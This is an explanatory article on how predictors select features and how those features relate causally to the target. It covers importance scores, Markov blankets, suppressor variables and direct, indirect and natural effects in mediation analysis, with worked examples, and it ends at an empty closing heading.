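# Direct, indirect and context-dependent effects in the interpretation of selected features

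## What does it mean for a predictor to select a feature?

A predictor is a rule for guessing one quantity, the target, from others, the features. For example, a hospital might want to predict whether a patient has lung cancer (the target) from the patient's age, smoking habits and cough (the features). The most common way to build a predictor is supervised learning, in which a computer fits a model to past examples whose targets are already known. Training adjusts the model until the values it returns, called the model outputs, are close to the known targets. The trained model can then return an output for each new patient. A feature is useful to the model if it improves the predictions, whether or not it causes the target.

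Many datasets contain far more features than a predictor needs. *An Introduction to Variable and Feature Selection* (Guyon and Elisseeff, 2003) describes studies of gene activity with fewer than 100 patients and between 6,000 and 60,000 measurements for each. Analysts select a subset of features to improve accuracy and reduce measurement costs, but often also to learn how a disease works. Genes selected because they predict cancer sometimes drive it, but a selected feature can also be a symptom, a by-product of the real cause, or a variable that only helps to interpret another one.

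### Ways of selecting features

The simplest methods are filters, which score each feature before anyone trains a predictor. A typical score is the correlation between feature Xᵢ and target Y,

R(i) = cov(Xᵢ, Y) / √(var(Xᵢ) · var(Y)),

which runs from −1 to 1. The analyst sorts the features by the size of the score and keeps the top of the list. This is cheap even with thousands of features. It also treats each feature in isolation, and correlation picks up only straight-line relations.

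Wrappers judge features in groups. A wrapper trains the predictor on one subset of the features after another and keeps the subset that predicts best. Thirty features already have more than a billion subsets, so in practice wrappers search by rules of thumb, for instance adding one feature at a time for as long as accuracy improves. Other methods build the selection into training itself. The best known is the lasso, which fits a linear model by minimising

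Σᵢ (yᵢ − ŷᵢ)² + λ Σⱼ |βⱼ|,

where yᵢ is the target in example i, ŷᵢ the model output and βⱼ the weight on feature j. The first sum measures error. The second puts a price on every weight, and λ sets the price. As λ rises, more weights become exactly zero, and the selected features are those whose weights do not.

All these methods can leave out features that matter. If two genes carry nearly the same information, a predictor needs only one of them. Guyon and Elisseeff distinguish useful features from relevant ones because a good subset for prediction may exclude many relevant but redundant features. A feature's absence from the list is therefore weak evidence that it is irrelevant.

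Analysts can also train the model on all the features first and rank them afterwards. Burk, Ewald and colleagues (2026) describe the two basic designs in *xplainfi*, a software package for such rankings. Permutation importance shuffles one feature's values across the examples and measures how much the error grows, without retraining the model. Leave-one-covariate-out importance trains a second model without the feature and compares its error with the original model's. Burk and colleagues add that a high importance score does not imply that the feature has a causal effect on the target.

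In a neural network, the candidate features come from the network's activations rather than from measured inputs. Activations are the numbers the network computes at each layer as it turns an input into an output. A feature can be a single unit or a direction in the space of activations, meaning a particular weighted sum of them. To find such directions, researchers train a probe. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes a linear probe as a small classifier of the form ŷ = g(Wh + b), where h is the activations at one layer, W and b are weights learned from labelled examples, and g is a function that turns the result into a prediction. If the probe can tell nouns from verbs, for example, information about parts of speech is present at that layer. *What do your logits know?* (2026) lists sentence structure, factual associations and truthfulness among the things researchers have recovered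 in this way. A successful probe does not show whether the network itself uses the information, just as a filter score does not show whether a gene does anything.

### Effect on the model output and effect on the target

Suppose a hospital's model predicts lung cancer risk using finger colour as an input, because yellow fingers are common among smokers. If someone changes "yellow" to "clean" in a patient's file, the predicted risk drops, but the patient's lungs are unchanged. Finger colour affects the model's output but not the target, and a sentence such as "finger colour matters for lung cancer risk" doesn't make clear which of the two is meant.

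Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye (2026), in *Null importance*, make the difference exact by defining what it would mean for a feature to be irrelevant in each sense. Feature j is irrelevant to the model output if the model f computes the same thing without it, that is, if some function g of the remaining features gives

f(x) = g(x₋ⱼ) for every possible input x.

It is causally irrelevant to the target if

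P(Y | do(Xⱼ = x)) = P(Y | do(Xⱼ = x′)) for every pair of values x and x′.

The expression do(Xⱼ = x) stands for an intervention that sets Xⱼ to x from outside, so that its usual causes no longer determine it. Anyone with access to the model can test the first condition by changing inputs and watching the output. The second condition concerns the world, so experiments on the model alone cannot settle it. *Linking Model Intervention to Causal Interpretation in Model Explanation* (Cheng, Xu and colleagues, 2024) makes the same point about the common practice of changing an input to see how the prediction changes. The change in prediction reflects association in the data, and it identifies a direct cause of the target only under further conditions.

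*General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) uses a small constructed example to illustrate how little a model's weights can reveal about which features cause the target. A linear model trained on five features explained 94 per cent of the variation in the target. Three of the features did not cause the target, yet all five weights were nearly equal in size, between 0.32 and 0.34.

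A model's output can contain information about a feature the model doesn't use. *Decomposition of Global Feature Importance into Direct and Associative Components (DEDACT)* (König, Freiesleben et al., 2021) gives the example of a model that uses zip code and job experience but not ethnicity. Permutation importance rates ethnicity as irrelevant, which correctly describes the model's computation. But ethnicity correlates with zip code, so information about it still reaches the output. The score would falsely reassure an auditor who wants to know whether the model treats ethnic groups alike.

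Which question to ask depends on how the answer will be used. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) argues this for one family of importance scores, using credit risk and biological discovery as cases that call for different choices. Someone checking a credit model needs to know what affects its output, while someone looking for a drug target needs to know what affects the disease. Guyon and Elisseeff report that biologists look for drug leads by ranking genes on how well they separate healthy from sick patients, but a gene whose activity changes only as a result of the illness would rank well and make a poor target. Researchers who study neural networks want to find the mechanism, meaning the steps by which the network produces its output, so they need to know which internal features take part in the computation.

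Prediction is enough for some purposes. *Introduction to Causal Inference* (Spirtes, 2010) gives the example of an insurer who finds fewer heart attacks among moderate drinkers of red wine. The insurer can use this association to set premiums even if the wine has no effect and wealthier people both drink more of it and live more healthily. An epidemiologist deciding whether to encourage wine drinking can't rely on the association, because a campaign would change who drinks wine and the association would no longer be a guide.

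### Chains, forks and colliders

Researchers distinguish such cases by drawing causal graphs, which are diagrams with an arrow from each variable to those it directly affects. Three variables can form three basic patterns, and Glymour (2026) gives everyday examples of them in *Causal inference methods for systematic reviews*.

- Chain: exercise → cholesterol → heart attack
- Fork: diet ← income → exercise
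- Collider: diet → weight ← exercise

In the chain, cholesterol is a mediator. Exercise lowers it, and lower cholesterol makes a heart attack less likely. In the fork, income is a confounder. People with low incomes tend both to eat worse and to exercise less, so diet and exercise go together even if neither acts on the other. In both patterns the two outer variables are associated, and the association disappears among people who share the same value of the middle one. The technical term is conditional independence: A and C are independent given B if, once B is known, learning A does not change the probabilities for C. (Real exercise also protects the heart by other routes, so comparing people with equal cholesterol would remove only part of that association.)

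A collider behaves the opposite way. Leaving income aside, if diet and exercise were unrelated, they would still be associated among people of the same weight, because someone who eats a lot but is no heavier than the others probably exercises more. Selecting a sample can have the same effect. Early studies of COVID-19 relied on people who had taken a test, who were disproportionately healthcare workers and the severely ill. Within that group, as Glymour recounts, working in healthcare appeared to protect against severe disease.

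In a graph, an intervention that sets a variable removes the arrows pointing into it and leaves the arrows pointing out. For example, paying people to exercise removes the arrow from income to exercise, but exercise still affects cholesterol.

### How a selected feature can relate to the target

*LUCAS and LUCAP* presents an artificial lung-cancer dataset whose makers specified every causal relation. The dataset has eleven features besides the target, and a table of invented probabilities determines how each variable depends on its direct causes. The numbers have no medical meaning (74 per cent of this population has lung cancer), but they make it possible to compare exactly the cancer rate when a feature is observed with the rate when it is set. The percentages below are calculated from the published probabilities. In each pair, the first figure is the cancer rate with the feature present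 and the second is the rate with it absent.

| Relation to lung cancer | Feature | Rate when observed | Rate when set from outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct cause | Smoking | 86% / 33% | 86% / 33% |
| Indirect cause | Anxiety | 80% / 62% | 80% / 62% |
| Effect | Coughing | 89% / 39% | 74% / 74% |
| Fellow effect of a common cause | Yellow fingers | 83% / 42% | 74% / 74% |
| Suppressor | Allergy | 74% / 74% (among people who cough: 81% / 94%) | 74% / 74% |
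| Context-dependent | Smoking, without the risk gene | 84% / 23% | 84% / 23% |
| | Smoking, with the risk gene | 99% / 87% | 99% / 87% |

Smoking is a direct cause in this graph because no measured variable stands between it and cancer. If the dataset also recorded damage to lung cells, smoking might become an indirect cause. Anxiety affects cancer only by making people smoke. Treating it would lower the cancer rate, but anxiety adds no information to a model that already has smoking as an input, so its weight can be zero. A feature can therefore affect the target without affecting the model output, which is the reverse of what happened with the edited patient file.

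Coughing predicts lung cancer because the cancer causes it. *Design and Analysis of the Causation and Prediction Challenge* (Guyon, Aliferis and colleagues, 2008), which describes a competition in predicting the results of interventions, notes that a ban on smoking may prevent lung cancer but cough medicine will not.

Yellow fingers and lung cancer are fellow effects of smoking. Aliferis, Statnikov and colleagues (2010) use this classic epidemiological example in *Local Causal and Markov Blanket Induction for Causal Discovery and Feature Selection* to warn against inferring causes from a predictor. A heavy smoker's tar-stained fingers predict lung cancer and heart attacks, but washing them does not change the risk of either. In the artificial data, people with yellow fingers have cancer about twice as often as people without, and the difference disappears entirely when someone sets the colour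 from outside.

Allergy is the least intuitive entry because it has no association with cancer, and a filter would discard it. But it causes coughing, so a cough is weaker evidence of cancer in a person with an allergy than in a person without one. A feature that helps by removing noise from another feature is called a suppressor.

Context-dependence can accompany any of the other relations. Smoking is a direct cause of cancer whether or not a person carries the risk gene, but it raises the cancer rate by 61 percentage points among people without the gene and by only 12 among carriers, most of whom get cancer even if they don't smoke. A single importance score for smoking would average over the two groups.

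Ranking these features by their correlation with lung cancer, as a filter does, mixes causes with features that are not causes. In a very large sample from this population, coughing would come first at 0.52, followed by smoking at 0.51 and yellow fingers at 0.38. The risk gene, a direct cause, has a correlation of only 0.22, and anxiety has one of 0.20. An analyst who kept the top three would have one cause of lung cancer and two features that nobody could use to prevent it.

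## Why do accurate predictors select features that do not act on the output?

Causes and effects of the target can both be good predictors, as smoking and coughing were for lung cancer. *Directed acyclic graphs and causal thinking in clinical risk prediction modeling* (Piccininni, Konigorski and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with two predictors of Alzheimer's disease. The gene variant APOE ε4 raises the risk of the disease, while the disease itself changes the level of the protein tau in the fluid around the brain and spinal cord. A diagnostic model can use either predictor, and its accuracy does not show which is the cause.

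### Strong and weak relevance

To work out which features a predictor needs, researchers first had to define relevance. Kohavi and John (1997), in *Wrappers for feature subset selection*, showed that four existing definitions gave three different answers on one small example. The example has five features, each 0 or 1. X₄ is always the opposite of X₂, and X₅ is always the opposite of X₃. The target is 1 exactly when X₁ and X₂ differ, so a predictor needs X₁ and one of X₂ and X₄, and has no use for X₃ or X₅. All five features were relevant under one definition, only X₁ was relevant under two others, and none were relevant under the fourth, because no single feature changes the odds of the target by itself.

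Kohavi and John's solution was to distinguish two degrees of relevance. Let Sᵢ stand for all the features other than Xᵢ. Feature Xᵢ is strongly relevant if, for some values that can occur,

P(Y | Xᵢ, Sᵢ) ≠ P(Y | Sᵢ).

In words, Xᵢ contains information about the target that all the other features together do not. The feature is weakly relevant if it fails this test but passes it for some smaller set S′ of the other features:

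P(Y | Xᵢ, S′) ≠ P(Y | S′).

A weakly relevant feature is informative but redundant, and a feature that meets neither condition is irrelevant. In the example, X₁ is strongly relevant, X₂ and X₄ are weakly relevant, and X₃ and X₅ are irrelevant. Both conditions compare probabilities given observed values and contain no intervention do(Xᵢ = x), so relevance in this sense concerns only the information a feature carries about the output.

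Which features are selected depends on the learning method as well as on their relevance. Suppose the target is 1 if X₃ is 1, or if X₁ and X₂ both are. All three features are strongly relevant. But if the method can only learn rules of the form "all of these features must be 1", its best rule uses X₃ alone and is right 87.5 per cent of the time. Kohavi and John also give an example of the opposite, in which a feature that never varies, and so carries no information, improves a simple classifier by supplying a constant that its formula lacks.

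### The Markov blanket

Tsamardinos and Aliferis (2003), in *Towards Principled Feature Selection*, connected these definitions to causal graphs. The link is the Markov blanket, the smallest set of features that, once known, makes all the other measured features useless for predicting the target. Their result assumes faithfulness, which means that every independence in the data comes from the causal graph and none from effects that happen to cancel exactly. Under that assumption the strongly relevant features are exactly the Markov blanket, and the blanket consists of

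- the direct causes of the target,
- its direct effects, and
- the other direct causes of those effects.

Only the direct causes act on the target. The weakly relevant features, which include indirect causes, are all the other features linked to the target by a path of arrows, whichever way the arrows point.

Accurate predictors select the target's direct effects, which do not act on it, because no variable stands between them and the target to make them redundant. A direct effect with several causes is a collider. Including it makes its other causes informative too, because they help to determine how much of the effect is due to the target. Indirect causes (chains) and variables that share a cause with the target (forks) add nothing once the direct causes are known.

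In the artificial lung-cancer data, the blanket therefore includes smoking, the risk gene, coughing and allergy, but not anxiety or yellow fingers.

Aliferis and colleagues state two conditions under which the blanket is also the best set of features to select. The learning method must be able to learn the true probabilities of the target given the blanket. The loss, the penalty for errors that training minimises, must be lowest only when those probabilities are exactly right and as few features as possible are used.

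Whether the best predictor needs a strongly relevant feature depends on the loss. *Consistent Feature Selection for Pattern Recognition in Polynomial Time* (Nilsson, Peña and colleagues, 2007) gives an example with a single feature X between 0 and 1, where the probability that the target is positive is X/2. Predicting that probability requires X, but someone who only has to guess yes or no can always guess no, because the probability never exceeds 50 per cent. X is therefore strongly relevant but useless under a loss that only counts wrong guesses. The example corrects an earlier statement by Kohavi and John that the best possible classifier must use every strongly relevant feature.

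Nilsson and colleagues also showed that part of the theorem holds without faithfulness. The strongly relevant features form the Markov blanket whenever every combination of feature values is possible, which random measurement noise usually ensures. Interpreting the blanket as the output's causes, its effects and the other causes of those effects still requires the assumptions about the graph. The condition on feature values fails when one feature exactly determines another, as X₂ determines X₄ in Kohavi and John's example. Several equally good blankets can then exist, a problem that *Analysis and Computational Dissection of Molecular Signature Multiplicity* examines for sets of genes.

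With unlimited data, a predictor could include weakly relevant features without losing accuracy. With little data, these features increase its error because each one adds a weight to estimate. Nilsson and colleagues simulated five pairs of features, where the second feature in each pair was a noisy copy of the first. Classifiers trained on 10 to 100 examples made more errors when they used all ten features than when they used only the five strongly relevant ones. When data is limited, dropping redundant features improves a predictor even if those features are indirect causes of the output.

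Piccininni and colleagues compared the blanket with the direct causes alone by generating 100,000 datasets from random causal graphs with 25 variables each and measuring the typical gap between predicted and observed risk. Among the 62,159 datasets that allowed a full comparison, the average gap was 0.0196 for models using the blanket, 0.0198 for models using all 24 available features, and 0.0221 for models using only direct causes. The blanket needed only about four features. The comparison probably understates the value of non-causes, because the simulation drew each outcome from a formula containing only its direct causes. A model with just those features can therefore predict risks that are correct on average and still distinguish poorly between individual patients.

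These results concern accuracy in the population that supplied the data. Piccininni and colleagues argue that a model that predicts an outcome from its effects is less likely to remain correct in other populations. For example, suppose tau is high in 80 per cent of people with Alzheimer's disease and in 10 per cent of people without it. If 10 per cent of the population has the disease, a person with high tau has a 47 per cent probability of having it. If 30 per cent has the disease, the probability is 77 per cent, although the disease affects tau in the same way. A test on new patients from the original population would not expose this weakness.

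### A worked example with four features

A small system shows how the best predictor can differ from the causal relations in several ways at once. Its graph is

X₁ → X₂ → Y → X₃ ← X₄,

and its equations are

X₂ = X₁ + e₂
Y = X₂ + e_Y
X₃ = Y + X₄ + e₃.

X₁, X₄ and the three noise terms are independent of one another, and each has mean 0 and variance 1. Intervening to raise X₂ by one raises Y by one. Intervening to raise X₁ by one has the same effect on Y, because X₂ rises with it. Intervening on X₃ or X₄ does not change Y.

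Now take any linear predictor w₁X₁ + w₂X₂ + w₃X₃ + w₄X₄. Substituting the equations into the difference between Y and the prediction gives

(1 − w₁ − w₂ − w₃)·X₁ + (1 − w₂ − w₃)·e₂ + (1 − w₃)·e_Y − (w₃ + w₄)·X₄ − w₃·e₃.

The five variables in this expression are independent with variance 1, so the average squared error is the sum of the squared coefficients:

(1 − w₁ − w₂ − w₃)² + (1 − w₂ − w₃)² + (1 − w₃)² + (w₃ + w₄)² + w₃².

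Setting w₄ = −w₃, w₂ = 1 − w₃ and w₁ = 0 makes three of the squares zero, whatever the value of w₃. What remains is (1 − w₃)² + w₃², which is smallest at w₃ = 1/2. The best predictor is therefore

0.5·X₂ + 0.5·X₃ − 0.5·X₄,

with an average squared error of 1/2.

If the dataset does not contain X₂, then w₂ has to be 0. The error from X₄ still disappears when w₄ = −w₃, and the first square disappears when w₁ = 1 − w₃. This leaves 2(1 − w₃)² + w₃², which is smallest at w₃ = 2/3. The best predictor becomes

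X₁/3 + (2/3)·(X₃ − X₄),

with an average squared error of 2/3.

| Feature | Relation to Y | Change in Y when the feature rises by one from outside | Correlation with Y | Weight | Weight if X₂ is missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X₁ | Indirect cause | 1 | 0.58 | 0 | 1/3 |
| X₂ | Direct cause | 1 | 0.82 | 1/2 | – |
| X₃ | Effect | 0 | 0.77 | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| X₄ | Other cause of the effect | 0 | 0 | −1/2 | −2/3 |

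A predictor fitted to the complete dataset gives X₁ a weight of zero, although X₁ affects Y as much as X₂ does. A predictor fitted without X₂ uses X₁, even though X₁ still acts on Y in the same way. Whether a predictor selects an indirect cause therefore depends on which other variables the dataset includes.

The two features that do not act on Y halve the best predictor's average squared error. The error is 1 with X₂ alone. Adding X₃ lowers it to 2/3, and then adding X₄ lowers it to 1/2. X₄ helps even though it is independent of Y, because X₃ contains both Y and X₄, and subtracting X₄ from X₃ leaves a less noisy measurement of Y.

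The weight on X₂ is also half its effect on Y, because the predictor puts equal weight on X₃. If someone raises X₂ by one in the world, Y and X₃ both rise by one, and the model output rises by 0.5 + 0.5 = 1. If someone edits only the recorded value of X₂, the output rises by 0.5. The split between X₂ and X₃ depends on how noisily each predicts Y, so measuring an effect of Y more precisely can remove most of the weight from a cause of Y. If the variance of e₃ were 0.1 instead of 1, the weight on X₃ would rise to 0.91 and the weight on X₂ would fall to 0.09.

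### Suppressors

X₄ is a suppressor, like allergy in the lung-cancer data. Suppressors attracted attention in brain research, where scientists train classifiers to recognise a mental state from many measurement channels, such as electrodes on the scalp. In *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013) warn against taking a large weight as a sign that the brain region under that electrode is involved. In their simple example, one channel records the brain signal of interest plus interference from the heartbeat, and another records only the heartbeat. Subtracting the second channel from the first recovers the signal perfectly. The second channel therefore gets a weight of −1, as large in size as the first channel's weight of 1, even though it contains nothing from the brain process under study.

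Usually the noise in two channels is related but not identical. Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, analyse this case in a system with two features (unrelated to the four above):

X₁ = Y + η₁
X₂ = η₂

The target Y is −1 or 1 with equal probability. The noise terms η₁ and η₂ are normally distributed with standard deviations s₁ and s₂ and correlation c, and both are independent of Y. A guess about Y based on X₂ alone is right half the time.

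But X₂ helps to estimate the noise in X₁. The best estimate of η₁ from η₂ is (c·s₁/s₂)·η₂, by the ordinary formula for a regression line. Subtracting this estimate from X₁ gives

X₁ − (c·s₁/s₂)·X₂ = Y + remaining noise.

The remaining noise has variance s₁²(1 − c²). It is independent of X₂, so X₂ has nothing further to contribute, and the best classifier simply checks whether the difference is positive or negative. The ratio of its weights is

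w₂/w₁ = −c·s₁/s₂.

Wilming and colleagues obtain the same ratio from the general formula for the best linear classifier, which multiplies the inverse of the noise covariance matrix by the difference between the class averages.

With s₁² = 0.8, s₂² = 0.5 and c = 0.8, the ratio is about −1.01, so the uninformative feature has a slightly larger weight in magnitude. Using it reduces the noise variance from 0.8 to 0.288 and the share of wrong guesses from about 13 per cent to about 3 per cent. Keeping only the features with the largest weights doesn't solve the problem. Wilming and colleagues describe a case with s₁² = 1, s₂² = 0.15 and c = −0.8, in which the suppressor's weight is more than twice that of the informative feature.

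A simulation in the 2013 paper by Haufe and colleagues has a similar imbalance. The first channel had a correlation of 0.83 with the target, and the second had a correlation of 0.04, close to the true value of zero. The best combination gave the second channel twice the weight of the first and reached a correlation of 0.92. In the paper's example, a surgeon who used such weights to decide where to cut might remove the wrong tissue and miss the right tissue. Weights on different time periods can be misread in the same way. To detect the brain's response to a picture, a classifier may subtract activity before the picture appeared from activity afterwards. The earlier period then has a large weight, although the brain could not yet have been responding.

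Medical data can contain suppressors too. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2026) describes a disease that is related to blood pressure but not to age. Blood pressure normally rises with age, so the same reading can be ordinary for a 75-year-old and high for a 30-year-old. A model that includes age can adjust each reading for what is normal at the patient's age. Age then has a weight in the model even though old and young people have the disease equally often. Lighting and weather can likewise be suppressors in photographs.

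Real suppressors are rarely completely unrelated to the target, as Wilming and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose X₂ also contains a little of the signal, so that X₂ = εY + η₂. The general formula then gives

w₂/w₁ = (ε·s₁² − c·s₁·s₂) / (s₂² − ε·c·s₁·s₂).

With the same variances and correlation as before, the weight on X₂ is negative when ε is small and reaches zero when ε is about 0.63. At that point X₂ has a correlation of 0.67 with the target, but it is a noisy copy of X₁ and adds nothing to the prediction from X₁. A feature's weight can therefore be large when the feature has no association with the target, and zero when the association is strong.

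Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues recommend looking at each feature's covariance with the model output instead of its weight. For the channel that records only the heartbeat, this covariance is zero. *Lifestyle and Transcriptional Signatures Associated with Ethnicity/Race-Related Variations in the Functional Connectome* applies the method to connections between brain regions for this reason. The method removes pure suppressors, but a feature that the target affects still scores highly, because covariance measures association.

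### When does a model use a feature?

Suppressors also complicate the everyday statement that a model "uses" a feature or "bases its decision on" it. The 2026 paper by Haufe and colleagues illustrates the difficulty with a system in which X₂ is independent of the target and

X₁ = Y − X₂.

The best predictor is X₁ + X₂, which equals Y. Both weights are 1, but the model output is statistically independent of X₂ because adding X₂ cancels the −X₂ in X₁.

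Whether the model counts as using X₂ depends on the test. If someone raises the recorded value of X₂ by one and leaves X₁ unchanged, the output rises by one, so X₂ takes part in the computation. If someone raises X₂ by one in the world, X₁ falls by one and the output stays the same. Someone who sees only the outputs can learn nothing about X₂. The earlier model that used zip codes but not ethnicity was the reverse case.

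The distinction matters to an auditor who finds that a protected attribute, such as sex or ethnicity, has a high importance score. The score may mean that the model treats groups differently. It may also mean, as Haufe, Wilming and colleagues point out, that the model is removing the attribute's influence from another feature. If X₂ in the example above were the attribute, deleting it from the model would make the outputs depend on the attribute.

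Wilming and colleagues propose that an importance score should be non-zero only for features that are statistically associated with the target. Haufe and colleagues argue that scientific discovery and choosing interventions both require this property, because a suppressor is not a sign of the target and changing it would not change the target. But the requirement is too strict as a general rule. In Kohavi and John's example, the target is 1 exactly when X₁ and X₂ differ. Neither feature alone is associated with the target, so both would have to score zero even though together they determine it. Wilming and colleagues list their focus on single features as a limitation of their analysis.

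The requirement is also too weak to identify causes, because the effect X₃ in the four-feature system would pass it. The weights alone do not show a feature's role either. In the system with X₁ = Y − X₂, equal weights of 1 cancel noise, but if the two features were independent and each contained its own evidence about the target, the same weights would add that evidence together.

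## How do direct, indirect and total effects differ?

A feature can affect the target along several paths at once, and the paths can work against each other. Pearl (2001), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, gives the example of a birth-control pill that may cause thrombosis (blood clots). Pregnancy also makes thrombosis more likely, and the pill prevents pregnancies. The pill could therefore cause some clots directly and prevent others indirectly, so its total effect could be harmful, beneficial or close to zero.

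Which effect matters depends on the question. In a hiring discrimination lawsuit, for example, the court asks whether the employer would have made the same decision about an applicant of a different sex or race with the same qualifications. Sex might also affect hiring indirectly, through qualifications, but the lawsuit does not concern that effect.

### Four definitions

Take a feature X, a mediator M and a target Y, with arrows X → M → Y and X → Y. Let Y(x, m) be the value Y would have if someone set X to x and M to m. Let M(x) be the value M would have if someone set only X to x. E stands for the average over a population. When X changes from 0 to 1, the effects are

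total effect = E[Y(1, M(1))] − E[Y(0, M(0))]
controlled direct effect at m = E[Y(1, m)] − E[Y(0, m)]
natural direct effect = E[Y(1, M(0))] − E[Y(0, M(0))]
natural indirect effect = E[Y(0, M(1))] − E[Y(0, M(0))].

Pearl illustrates direct, indirect and total effects with a drug that causes headaches. Patients with headaches take aspirin, which may affect the disease being treated or change how well the drug works.

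- The total effect compares giving the drug with withholding it, while patients take as much aspirin as they like. It tells a doctor whether to prescribe the drug under existing habits.
- The controlled direct effect compares the same two options when everyone takes a fixed dose of aspirin. It helps to decide whether patients on the drug should take aspirin.
- The natural direct effect compares them when each patient takes the amount of aspirin he or she would take without the drug. It tells the manufacturer whether the drug would still work if it no longer caused headaches.
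- The natural indirect effect withholds the drug but gives each patient the amount of aspirin he or she would have taken with it.

There is no controlled indirect effect, because holding a variable fixed can block the path through M but not the arrow from X to Y.

Robins and Greenland (1992) introduced the natural effects in *Identifiability and exchangeability for direct and indirect effects*. They used the term "pure direct effect", and Pearl changed "pure" to "natural", according to *Causal Etiology of the Research of James M. Robins* (2015). Earlier research had mostly used linear models, in which the controlled and natural direct effects are equal. In the four-feature system, for instance, X₁ has a total effect of 1 on Y and a direct effect of 0 by either definition.

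### A worked example with interaction

The definitions give different answers when X and M interact, meaning that the effect of one depends on the value of the other. Suppose

M = X
Y = X + M + X·M,

and someone raises X from 0 to 1. The equation for Y gives Y(0, 0) = 0, Y(1, 0) = 1, Y(0, 1) = 1 and Y(1, 1) = 3.

| Effect | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Total | Y(1, 1) − Y(0, 0) | 3 |
| Natural direct | Y(1, 0) − Y(0, 0) | 1 |
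| Natural indirect | Y(0, 1) − Y(0, 0) | 1 |
| Controlled direct, M = 0 | Y(1, 0) − Y(0, 0) | 1 |
| Controlled direct, M = 1 | Y(1, 1) − Y(0, 1) | 2 |

The natural direct and indirect effects add up to 2, not 3. The remaining 1 comes from the product X·M, which is zero unless both variables are raised. In 2013 the epidemiologist Tyler VanderWeele proposed a three-way decomposition that counts this part separately, as a mediated interaction:

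total effect = natural direct effect + natural indirect effect + mediated interaction.

The interaction can account for the whole effect. *Simpson's Paradox in COVID-19 Case Fatality Rates* describes a drug that activates a protein and then attacks the disease together with it. Neither the drug nor the activated protein works alone, so the natural direct and indirect effects are both zero even though the total effect is not.

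Many researchers prefer two parts that add up to the total, so they include the interaction in one of them. Robins and Greenland's "total indirect effect" holds X at 1 instead of 0 while M changes, which gives Y(1, 1) − Y(1, 0) = 2. Miles (2022), in *On the Causal Interpretation of Randomized Interventional Indirect Effects*, calls this quantity the natural indirect effect, although Pearl's definition of that term gives 1. Two analysts who agree on every number in the example could therefore disagree about whether one third or two thirds of the effect passes through M.

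The direct effect depends on context. In this example, the controlled direct effect is 1 + m, where m is the value at which M is held. The natural direct effect averages the controlled direct effects into a single number, weighted by how common each value of M is when X is 0. If M were already 1 for 30 per cent of people with X at 0, the natural direct effect would be 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 2 = 1.3, even though the equation for Y had not changed. The natural direct effect also depends on the starting value of X. With M = X again, raising X from 1 to 2 has a natural direct effect of 2.

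This limits one of Pearl's arguments for studying the direct effect of the birth-control pill. He points out that the total effect varies with women's chances of becoming pregnant, while the direct effect reflects a stable biological relationship that should carry over to other populations. That is true of the natural direct effect if the pill affects clotting equally in pregnant and non-pregnant women. Otherwise, the average direct effect also varies with the pregnancy rate.

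### Direct relative to which variables?

Pearl defines a direct effect as one that is "not mediated by other variables in the model", which is why recording lung damage could turn smoking from a direct cause of cancer into an indirect one. In the worked example, suppose a researcher finds a way to measure a step D between X and Y, and the equations turn out to be

D = X
M = X
Y = D + M + D·M.

Raising X from 0 to 1 still raises Y by 3. But X no longer has an arrow to Y, so its direct effect, with D and M both held fixed, is zero. If the dataset contained neither D nor M, all of the effect would be direct.

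A claim that X directly affects Y is incomplete unless it names the variables held fixed. A claim about the total effect doesn't need to name any, because the total effect is defined only by comparing Y under two settings of X.

### Assumptions for estimating the effects

An experimenter can estimate the total effect by randomising X and a controlled direct effect by randomising both X and M. For the natural effects, analysts usually rely on assumptions. Naimi, Kaufman and MacLehose (2014), in *Mediation misgivings*, list four, each of which must hold after adjustment for the measured background variables:

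1. X and Y have no hidden common cause.
2. M and Y have no hidden common cause.
3. X and M have no hidden common cause.
4. X does not affect any common cause of M and Y.

A controlled direct effect requires only the first two. In the simplest case, where no background variables need adjustment, Pearl's formulas for the natural effects are

natural direct effect = Σₘ (E[Y | X = 1, M = m] − E[Y | X = 0, M = m]) · P(M = m | X = 0)

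natural indirect effect = Σₘ E[Y | X = 0, M = m] · (P(M = m | X = 1) − P(M = m | X = 0)).

Everything on the right-hand side is an average or a probability that an analyst can calculate from observations, provided the data contain the necessary combinations of X and M. In the worked example, M always equals X, so nobody has X = 1 and M = 0. An analyst could calculate the total effect of 3 from such data, but not how much of it is direct and how much is indirect.

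Randomising X rules out hidden causes that X shares with M or Y, but M and Y can still share hidden causes with each other. *Causal Etiology of the Research of James M. Robins* describes a hypothetical trial of a programme that helps smokers quit, in which researchers ask how much of the reduction in heart attacks comes from lower blood pressure. The researchers randomise who enters the programme but not who develops high blood pressure, so people who develop it may differ from the others in diet or in genes that also affect the heart.

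A small system shows how large the resulting error can be. Let U be a hidden variable, and let

M = X + U
Y = U,

where a coin toss determines X. Neither X nor M affects Y. The average of Y is the same for both values of X, so the experiment correctly finds a total effect of zero. But Y equals M − X in every observation. A regression of Y on X and M therefore fits perfectly, with a weight of −1 on X and 1 on M. An analyst who trusted it would report a direct effect of −1 and an indirect effect of 1 that happen to cancel, when in fact there is neither. The error arises because M is a collider. Among people with the same M, those with X = 1 must have a lower U.

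Measuring more background variables can help with hidden common causes of M and Y, but not with one that X itself affects. Miles gives an example from a Nigerian treatment programme, where he and his colleagues studied whether patients' adherence to their pills explained why one combination of HIV drugs failed more often than another. Suppose one combination had worse side effects, which made patients skip pills and also affected the outcome in some other way. The side effects would then be a common cause of adherence (M) and the outcome (Y) that depends on the drug combination (X). Even a well-run randomised trial of the two combinations could not rule this out.

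Robins and Greenland found that even a crossover trial, in which each participant receives both treatments at different times, cannot separate direct from indirect effects without special assumptions. If X and M interact, randomising both is not enough either. Such an experiment can still show how much of the effect controlling the mediator would remove, which is the total effect minus the controlled direct effect. In the worked example, holding M at 0 would remove 2 of the 3 units. That amount is useful for deciding whether to intervene on M, but it is larger than Pearl's natural indirect effect because it includes the interaction.

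### Combinations that nobody can observe

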